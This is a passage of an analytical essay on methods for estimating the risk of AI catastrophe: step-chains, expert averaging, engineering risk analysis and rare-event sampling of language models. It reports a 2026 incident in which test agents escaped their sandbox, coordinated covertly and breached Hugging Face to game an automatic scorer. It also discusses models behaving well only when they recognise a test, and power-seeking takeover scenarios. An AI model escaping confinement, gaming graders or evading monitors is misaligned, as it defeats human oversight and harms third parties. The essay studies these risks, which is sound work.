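| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
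| This grows until almost everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** | **69%** |

Splitting p(doom) into steps shows where people disagree, which a single figure can't. The superforecasters gave the first three steps a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they gave the last three a combined 0.5%, against his 25%, because they expected people to stop the dangerous systems they built.

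The superforecasters also doubted that losing power to AI would necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this last step as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Someone might think, for example, that the AI systems would make good use of the future. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% estimate for this step, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

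The fifth step is the hardest to judge. Carlsmith points out that a system that seeks power may not get it, because it might need computing capacity, laboratories and slow physical experiments, all of which people could notice. After a frightening accident, governments might ban whole classes of AI. Nuclear accidents helped turn the United States away from nuclear power, and people have refrained from cloning humans. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and the climate problem is still getting worse. A quick repair could also hide the fault. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. Carlsmith's 40% is his judgement of how these considerations balance, and they don't rule out 20% or 60%.

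Small changes at each step have a large combined effect. If Carlsmith had given every step ten percentage points less, his result would have been 1.6%. With ten points more, and the last step capped at 100%, it would have been about 13%. Changes to the steps with the lowest probabilities matter most, because ten points is a quarter of 40% but only about a tenth of 95%. Both results assume that his estimates were too high, or too low, at every step. If his errors were random, many would cancel out.

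He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Bates looked for new figures for the separate steps and found none, so it is unclear which steps' estimates had changed.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Trump won, but this doesn't prove that Silver reasoned badly, since events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, nevertheless used the forecast as an example of a mistake people make on many subjects. Anyone who gives each of six stages about even odds and multiplies them ends up near 1 in 64, or 1.6%, whatever the stages are.

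*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes his diagnosis that Silver probably judged every stage by what he believed in August, when he should have judged each later stage by assuming Trump had already passed the earlier ones. A Trump who had won months of primaries would have been a much stronger candidate than Silver thought.

Estimating each stage properly can feel reckless, because some stages may need probabilities as high as 90%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, uses an example from late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That might have meant an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of surviving the party convention. People who have read about overconfidence hesitate to say 90%, but if they never go that high, they can make anything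 look improbable by adding stages.

Soares suspects that this happened to Carlsmith. Hesitant answers to six questions give about 1.6% and hesitant answers to three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Carlsmith's report also contains a three-step version, for which Soares quotes probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as with six steps. This is weak evidence against the suspicion. If the format had produced the estimate, halving the number of steps should have raised it, but Carlsmith could have noticed if his two answers didn't match.

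Soares found a small effect in his own numbers. His estimate was 77% using three steps and 69% using all six.

The underlying problem is that the steps may have a common cause. Suppose there are two possibilities, each with a probability of 50%. Either AI is hard to control and society is careless, in which case each of six steps has a 90% chance, or the opposite is true and each has a 10% chance. Someone who considers any one step in isolation will correctly say 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but the true probability of all six is:

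0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%

The correct conditional probabilities are 50% for the first step, 82% for the second, 89% for the third and about 90% for each of the rest. The later figures are higher because, once two bad things have happened, it is fairly clear which kind of world this is. Multiplying these figures also gives 26.6%, so the error comes from failing to revise the probabilities of the later steps, not from multiplying.

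Carlsmith's steps probably share some causes. An AI that is good at deceiving people could pass its safety tests, then behave well after deployment until it was too late to stop it. That would raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth steps together. Soares adds that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but not take over completely. Carlsmith replied that he had been thinking of revising the fifth step for this reason. Raising it from 40% to 80% would double his estimate to about 10%. He sees much less connection between other factors, such as how soon advanced AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

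One way to look for the bias is to ask people for the overall probability as well as the steps:

| Who answered | Product of the steps | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, on Carlsmith's question | 0.2% | 1% |
| All 42 people in Bates's survey | 18.7% | 23.2% |
| The 14 of them who called themselves experts | 29.6% | 39.1% |

Multiplying gave the lower answer each time. Part of the gap may come from using group figures, because the product of several medians or averages need not equal the median or average of each person's own product. The direct answers aren't necessarily better, since people tend to overestimate small probabilities. Still, the superforecasters' two answers differ by a factor of five, so at least one must be a poor summary of what they believed.

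A chain also leaves out every route that skips one of its steps. Soares gives the example of someone deploying a dangerous system by accident, without any strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith suggests that alignment might be easy and people might still get it wrong, but he doubts that such routes account for anywhere near half of the risk. Even if they accounted for half, his 5% would become 10%, before allowing for a flaw in the whole argument.

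*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a different complaint, that the steps describe how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when the real task is to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. On this view, it is survival that requires many conditions to hold. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have tentative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

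Carlsmith objected that people might survive even if one or more of the three conditions failed. If they had a 50% chance in that case, their overall chance of survival would be 22.5% + 0.5 × 77.5%, or about 61%. The survival chain is therefore no more trustworthy than the catastrophe chain. But writing out both can reveal an error, because if the two probabilities add up to far less than 100%, at least one is wrong.

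### Too much detail

A good story can cause the opposite error. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although their scenario required the same break in relations plus an invasion. This error is called the *conjunction fallacy*. The invasion explained why relations might end, which made the whole sequence easier to believe.

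AI scenarios can have the same effect, and a reader who finds one vivid may never count the steps it requires. Soares describes an AI that builds tiny machines, which spread silently until they are in everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. The AI would have to design the machines without much trial and error, find people to make the first parts, avoid detection, reach every human being and succeed on the first attempt. If each of these five steps had a 60% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have about an 8% chance of working.

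This lowers the probability of that plan but doesn't limit the probability of catastrophe, because Soares offers the machines as one example among many. Carlsmith replied that the stories become harder to tell without such weapons or unlimited hacking ability. If every convincing story relies on the same few abilities, those abilities should be a separate step in the chain.

Adding more routes to disaster can inflate an estimate, just as adding more steps to one route can shrink it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* applies this warning to arguments that something could happen in any of several ways. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 5%, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the right figure for each is 1%, that chance is less than 10%. Splitting an event into parts makes the problem worse, because people tend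 to give the parts together more probability than the whole.

The strength of either complaint depends on how an argument's steps relate to each other and to the catastrophe, not just on how many there are. Carlsmith imagines someone predicting that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying is right in that case, because the three events are independent and the prediction needs all of them. The complaint about stories is strongest when a catastrophe depends on independent details in the same way. The complaint about long chains is strongest when one hidden factor drives several steps, or when a catastrophe could easily happen without one of them.

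Carlsmith's chain is somewhere in between. Almost any story of AI taking power includes most of his steps, so he has added few unnecessary ones. But the fourth and fifth steps are probably so closely related that someone can't judge the fifth well without first deliberately imagining the trillion dollars of damage. This is a good reason to think 5% was somewhat too low given his other beliefs. It doesn't support 69%, which depends on Soares's much higher estimates for the steps themselves.

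### When the steps are uncertain

Bates thought the usual calculation overstates the risk. He surveyed 42 readers of forums where people discuss AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes AI will be invented and leaves out deliberate misuse. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, although about one in twenty was 50% or higher. His headline figure is 1.6%.

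The results are mostly low because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. If one step gets 5%, the product can't exceed 5%, even if every other step gets 100%. With six steps, there are six chances to draw a very low answer. Bates concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world, and that a few high-risk worlds raise the average.

Whether this matters for a decision depends on which average one uses. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is:

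0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1%

The median is one in a million, ten thousand times lower than the mean of 1%. The mean is the right figure for estimating how much harm to expect. If 1,000 planets were in this position, the risk would really be 10% on about 100 of them, and about ten of those would suffer the catastrophe. The other 900 would almost certainly be fine. Ten in 1,000 is 1%, the same as the mean, and a government that planned for a risk of one in a million would be prepared for almost none of these disasters.

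The median is useful for showing what a government would probably discover if it could find out the true risk, in this case that there was very little to worry about. The risk is 1% until the government finds out, but 90% of the time the answer would save the cost of unnecessary precautions. That is a good argument for Bates's recommendation to spend more on finding out.

The mean's weakness is that it depends almost entirely on the probability given to the alarming view. If the person in the example cut that probability from 10% to 1%, the mean would fall to 0.1% and the median would stay the same. People who agree that the risk is probably tiny can still disagree tenfold about the figure that matters, so they should argue about how plausible the alarming view is.

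Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which gives very low results much more influence than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of his 5,000 results is about 9.6%, which is the better estimate for a decision if one accepts his simulation.

But the simulation has a problem too, because it combines one person's answer to the first step with other people's answers to the rest. Someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the others, and mixing the answers loses that connection. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose to about 17.3% and the geometric mean to about 2.3%. He considers this too small a change to undermine his argument, but mixing the answers had removed nearly half of the ordinary mean. The part of his conclusion that still holds is that opinions about AI risk are very lopsided, with many low figures and a few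 very high ones.

### Averaging five opinions

The same choice arises whenever a survey reports one figure for many people, as the gap between the AI Impacts medians and means showed. If five experts put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 12.2% and the median is 1%.

A third method is to average the *odds*, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. To get the geometric mean, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

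(0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0102

These odds correspond to a probability of about 1.0%. The three methods react very differently when one expert becomes more extreme:

| Method | The original five | Lowest answer becomes one in a billion | Highest answer becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.6% |

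The case for the arithmetic mean is the same as in the example of the planets. If one of the five experts is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is 12.2%. But the expert who said 50% contributes ten of those 12.2 points. If this expert was exaggerating, or said 50% to mean "no idea", the average is largely arbitrary.

No single expert can move the median far by giving an absurd answer, so it is a sensible way to describe the opinion of a large group. But it ignores how far the other estimates are from it. If the top two experts both raised their estimates to 99%, the median would still be 1%, and that can't be right if those two know something the others don't.

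The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and gives the step from 0.1% to 0.01% about as much weight as the step from 1% to 0.1%. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, their geometric mean also doubles, so it makes no difference whether one averages before or after the update. The order does matter with the arithmetic mean, since averaging the five new probabilities gives 17.4%, while doubling the odds of the old average gives 21.8%.

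This method's weakness is that tiny answers can greatly change the result. A single expert's answer of one in a billion lowers the result tenfold, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. To use the method, the XPT's organisers would first have had to replace every answer of 0% with some small number, and their choice of number could have determined the result.

Geometric averaging does well on ordinary forecasting questions. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a version of it beat simple averaging on questions about world politics, especially when they pushed the result further from 50%. This adjustment makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them, but it is hard to justify for AI researchers who have read the same arguments. It could also shrink a small probability greatly. Squaring the odds, for example, would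 turn 1% into about 0.01%.

The best way to average experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If they share a general picture of AI and differ because of random errors, the geometric mean or the median will remove much of that error. If they hold rival theories, of which at most one can be right, the arithmetic mean is better. People who compare AI with electricity and people who compare it with a more capable species seem to hold rival theories, and averaging their odds would produce a number that fits neither theory.

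Even then, the weights need not be equal. A government that gave a 5% weight to the expert who said 50%, and divided the rest equally among the other four, would get 5.1% instead of 12.2%. It would have to explain its weights, but anyone who takes a plain average also chooses weights by deciding whom to ask.

### Methods from engineering

For decades, engineers have combined steps, alternative routes and expert opinions in *probabilistic risk assessment*. They often use a *fault tree*, which starts with a disaster and works back to its causes. If several safeguards must all fail, the engineer multiplies their probabilities of failure. If any one of several faults would be enough, the engineer adds their probabilities, which is roughly correct when they are small. An *event tree* starts with a first fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. These trees can include both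 the long chains that worry Soares and the alternative routes he wants to add.

A cause that can produce several failures at once has to be counted separately. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flood that ruins both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 900. A *Bayesian network* can represent this as a diagram linking the flood to both generators, so that learning one has failed raises the estimated chance that the other has too.

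In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a French organisation, adapt these tools to AI. They have tested their approach most thoroughly on cyberattacks. They first choose a scenario, with a particular kind of attacker, target and method, and estimate the damage without AI. Then they ask experts how each part of the estimate would change if attackers had an AI model with a certain benchmark score.

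The calculation has four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The chance of success is itself a chain of steps. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of breaking in | 50% | 60% |
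| Chance of then spreading through the network | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then doing damage | 25% | 30% |
| Damage per successful attack | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$20 million** | **$65 million** |

Without AI, there are 200 attempts a year and 5% succeed, which makes ten successful attacks. With AI, there are 360 attempts and 9% succeed, which makes about 32. Each input rises by 80%, but the number of successful attacks more than triples.

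In the full method, experts give a most likely value and a range for each input, and see one another's answers before settling on final ones. A computer then draws a value from each range, calculates the damage and repeats this many times. The output is a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $200 million". Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to compare such figures with a limit, as in aviation. US authorities require that faults which would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The computer has to draw related inputs jointly, or the result will have the same defect as Bates's simulation.

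The method suits cyberattacks because they happen often. If the model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it doesn't, the analysts can find out which input was wrong. Murray and colleagues also intend the method for loss of control over AI, but nobody has a baseline for the first inputs, which are how many AI systems would try to take over, how often they would try and how many attempts would succeed. Experts can estimate these inputs, but the result would have the same difficulties as Carlsmith's, though with better records of how it was reached.

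Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on proofs of safety. To be confident that a system is safe, a company has to be extremely confident in each claim the conclusion depends on. If it needs 20 independent claims and is 99% sure of each, it can be only 82% sure that all of them are true.

### How well the method has worked

The most famous test is the Reactor Safety Study, which a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen produced for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The team used fault trees and event trees to estimate that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

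A reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted in March 1979. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total. Rasmussen's figure implies 0.25 core melts over that time and about a 22% chance of at least one, so a single accident is only weak evidence against the estimate. The study had also drawn attention to small leaks and human error, both of which were involved at Three Mile Island.

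The worldwide record is less favourable. From Rasmussen's figure, we would expect one core-melt accident in about 20,000 reactor-years. There have been three major ones in that time, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimate were right for every reactor, the probability of three or more would have been about 8%. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was very different. But it suggests that the estimate was too low by a factor of perhaps three, which would be a very good result for a forecast of AI catastrophe.

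Fukushima also shows that treating failures as independent can understate risk. In 2011 a single tsunami flooded the backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Anyone who had multiplied the failure rates of the generators and the three reactors would have considered this practically impossible.

The Space Shuttle is a harsher test. After the *Challenger* disaster in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, in 135 flights, or about 1 in every 68.

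| Estimate per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00135 | about 1 in a million |

The record practically rules out the managers' figure and fits the engineers' well. The managers hadn't derived their number from a fault tree, so its error isn't evidence against that method. According to NASA's guide to risk assessment, the agency turned away from numerical estimates because an early calculation had given the Apollo programme a very low chance of success. Six of the seven attempted Moon landings then succeeded, so the calculation was probably too pessimistic, and NASA drew the wrong lesson from it.

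Feynman thought the best guide was the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman considered 1 in 50 more appropriate for mature designs, and thought great care might bring the risk below 1 in 100. The reactor team also had failure rates for pumps and valves. Estimates of AI takeover have no comparable starting point, and Carlsmith had to supply all six of his inputs by judgement.

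More data didn't remove the disagreement entirely. Around the end of the shuttle programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned to recalculate the risk of the early flights, and got about 1 in 10 per flight. At that rate, there was only an 8% chance that all 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last would return safely. Either the early crews were lucky or the analysts, who by then knew about every fault, had overcorrected.

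## What can be measured in models and learned from incidents

NASA had only 135 shuttle flights to learn from, but an AI company can run a model millions of times before releasing it and measure how often it misbehaves. The worst behaviour may still be too rare to appear in the tests, and even an accurate rate of misbehaviour is not enough to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

### What a clean test record proves

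Suppose a company runs a model 3,000 times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. To be equally confident of fewer than one failure a day, the company would need three million such runs.

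The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But the limit applies only to the kinds of task tested. A model that answers 3,000 short questions safely might still fail often on a job that takes a week. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by simulating deployment with prompts like those real users send. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method also stops being useful once the behaviour is rare enough.

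### Estimating failures that never appear

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two approaches to estimating the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, when the inputs come from a fully specified mix. The goal is to estimate this probability even when ordinary sampling would never produce such an output.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare event by making the event more common in testing and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a particular word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A researcher could put the word in half of her test prompts and count each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure, because the word is now 500,000 times as common as usual. If the model fails on 500 of 1,000 prompts, her estimate is 500 ÷ 500,000 ÷ 1,000, or one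 in a million, which is correct. In general, she multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the prompt's normal probability and q(x) is its probability in the altered mix.

*Activation extrapolation* doesn't require any observed failures. The researcher records the model's internal state in n ordinary runs, just before it chooses a word. She splits each state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real states into n² artificial ones. Her estimate of the rare output's probability is the share of these artificial states that would produce it. This works if the two parts are independent. If their extreme values tend to occur together, the estimate will be too low, as it was for the backup generators hit by the same flood.

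Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on three very small language models. The rare event was the model choosing a particular next *token* (a word or part of a word). They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to learn the true probabilities, and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities with only 65,536 runs.

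They scored the estimates with a proper scoring rule that depends on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q:

penalty = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Someone who says one in a billion when the true probability is 1 in 100,000 gets a penalty of almost 10,000. The penalty for the reverse error is only about 8. A squared-error penalty such as the Brier score would be negligible in both cases, at about 0.0000000001.

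Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve to the model's scores for each token, was barely better than giving the same guess every time.

Importance sampling requires finding at least some inputs that cause the failure, which isn't always possible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that passes its input through SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that leads to a chosen output would take an infeasible amount of computation, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the result as random. A dangerous model might similarly have a trigger that testers can't find, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation even though it performed worse than importance sampling.

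Their experiment was much simpler than the problem people worry about, in which a model would evade its overseers over many steps. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output was a single token, which a company could just block. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searches for rare events in the model's internal states instead of in text. Text is harder to search because it can't change by small amounts.

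### Forecasting the worst query

A company may know how a model responds to 1,000 queries and want to estimate how it would respond to the worst of a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They first measure each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that sending it once produces the bad behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer once might still have a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful one the next time, so this probability is much more informative than a single pass or fail.

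They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst query among n, they assume that −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast continues at that rate:

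| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They tested this on several Claude models, using sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For harmful requests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have had much larger errors. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety.

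They also asked models multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off, and varied the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points where no test had yet made the model prefer the bad option. Companies most need a forecast in those cases. A model's choice in a quiz may also differ from what it would do with real tools.

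The total risk can be high even if every query is nearly safe. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad output give a 63% chance of at least one. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking them at the scale of billions of queries would have cost too much. They also assumed that real users send the same kinds of query as the testers.

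### The same question, 10,000 times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer thousands of times may eventually get a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

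Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time. They sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original was to give it. The copy has to stay similar to the original, or a few answers with huge weights will dominate the estimate. With a well-chosen copy, they matched the results of ordinary sampling using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

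Small changes in a request's wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. The lower figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, and an importance sampling estimate can be far too low if the altered copy misses some kinds of harmful answer. But many of the other estimates also changed by a factor of ten or more, so testing one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to another.

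These probabilities also depend on the AI judge that decides which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 could consist entirely of false alarms. The judge could also miss harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough misaligned model might learn to produce harmful answers that the judge doesn't recognise.

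One way to estimate how often a language model gives rare, harmful answers is to build an altered copy of the model, which requires access to its internal workings. Liu, Didier and colleagues use the original model instead in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). They start many answers and regularly shift computing effort towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end badly. New methods are appearing quickly, but *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

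### From a bad output to a catastrophe

Suppose these methods worked perfectly and showed that a model produces 1,000 dangerous outputs a day, or 365,000 a year. If each output had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a catastrophe, the annual risk would be about 0.04%. If the chance were one in a million, the annual risk would be about 31%. Measuring the outputs more accurately can't show which chance is closer to the truth.

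For an output to cause a catastrophe, a person or an AI agent has to act on it, with enough skill and resources to do serious damage. The action has to get past monitoring and security, and the harm has to spread faster than people can contain it. A company can measure the first step, the model's output, and the result could be an input to a causal risk model like SaferAI's, but the other inputs would still be mostly judgement.

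Even the first link may be wrong if the model can tell when it is being tested. A model might recognise 99.9% of tests and behave perfectly in them, but misbehave in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate in tests would be 0.001%, and there would be a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 test runs. If it always recognised real use, its failure rate there would be 1%, a thousand times higher. Extreme value theory can't correct for this, because the test results contain no trace of the misbehaviour.

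Wu and Hilton suggest testing such a model on a mix of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every situation the model might face in use. Researchers could then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic across that mix. They would need a method that can find very rare failures, and a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident.

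A change in how people use a model also makes the extrapolation unreliable. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, an attacker who finds that prompt can cause the failure with every query. Companies also give newer models longer tasks and more access to other systems, so last year's queries may be a poor sample of next year's.

### The Hugging Face breach

Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in normal use. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online anyway, exchanged messages through software they weren't supposed to use for this, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company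 that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

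The breach counts against the view that people will notice dangerous behaviour in time. A team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. The agents' cooperation also bears on the XPT sceptics' argument that an AI would face several armed forces at once, because that AI might be thousands of agents working together.

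But the agents were trying to get a better test score, and there is no sign that they aimed to harm anyone. Some refused on ethical grounds to take part in the attack. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitoring should do well on this case.

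According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether an agent would have been willing to do something even worse under different circumstances. That matters more for estimating the probability of extinction than the number of agents does. The 700 attackers were mostly copies of one model reading the same messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 700. Greenblatt and his colleagues were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or check its report.

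### How far one incident should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much someone should change their mind after an event. It is simplest in odds:

new odds of catastrophe = old odds × P(incident | catastrophe) / P(incident | no catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means an existential catastrophe that AI eventually causes, and "incident" means a breach about as serious as this one by the end of 2026. Suppose someone thinks that such an incident had a 60% chance if the world is heading for a catastrophe and a 30% chance if it isn't. The first chance is twice the second, so the incident doubles the odds of catastrophe. A person who started at 10% had odds of 1 to 9, which become 2 to 9, or 18.2%. A person who started at 0.1% goes to 0.2%.

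| Chance of such an incident if catastrophe is coming | Chance if it isn't | Ratio | 0.1% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 0.12% | 11.8% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 0.5% | 35.7% |

A ratio of 5 seems too high. It implies that such breaches would be rare in a world where AI turns out well, but capable agents and careless testing could easily cause one there too. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models also broke into real systems during security tests, partly because of a misconfigured test environment. Similar accidents at two companies suggest that the way companies were running these tests made a breach fairly likely, whether or not AI eventually turns out well. A ratio between 1.2 and 2 is easier to defend, though it is still a judgement.

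People who were surprised by the breach should generally raise their estimates of catastrophe more than people who expected it. To be consistent, a person can multiply their estimate by at most 1/P, where P is the probability they gave the incident beforehand. Someone who gave it a 50% chance can at most double their estimate, while someone who gave it 5% could multiply theirs by up to 20. A sceptic who was confident that nothing like this would happen therefore has a greater need to justify an unchanged estimate than one who expected many accidents but no catastrophe.

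The same likelihoods, 60% and 30%, imply that the person who started at 10% should have dropped to about 6% if 2026 had ended without such an incident. If someone raises their estimate after each incident but never lowers it when none occurs, the estimate can only rise.

Even with a ratio of 2, the two people remain far apart, at 18.2% and 0.2%. The second person would need about seven independent incidents of the same strength to move from 0.1% to 10%. The incidents of 2026 don't count as seven independent ones, because several occurred in the same kind of test and had similar causes.

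Reactions to an incident can also change the risk. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", delayed training and tightened its security. If other companies and governments react strongly enough, someone could reasonably end up less worried than before the incident. Several concerned participants in FRI's 2023 project became less worried when policymakers began to pay attention. Applying Bayes' rule to the numbers above doesn't account for such reactions unless the likelihoods already do.

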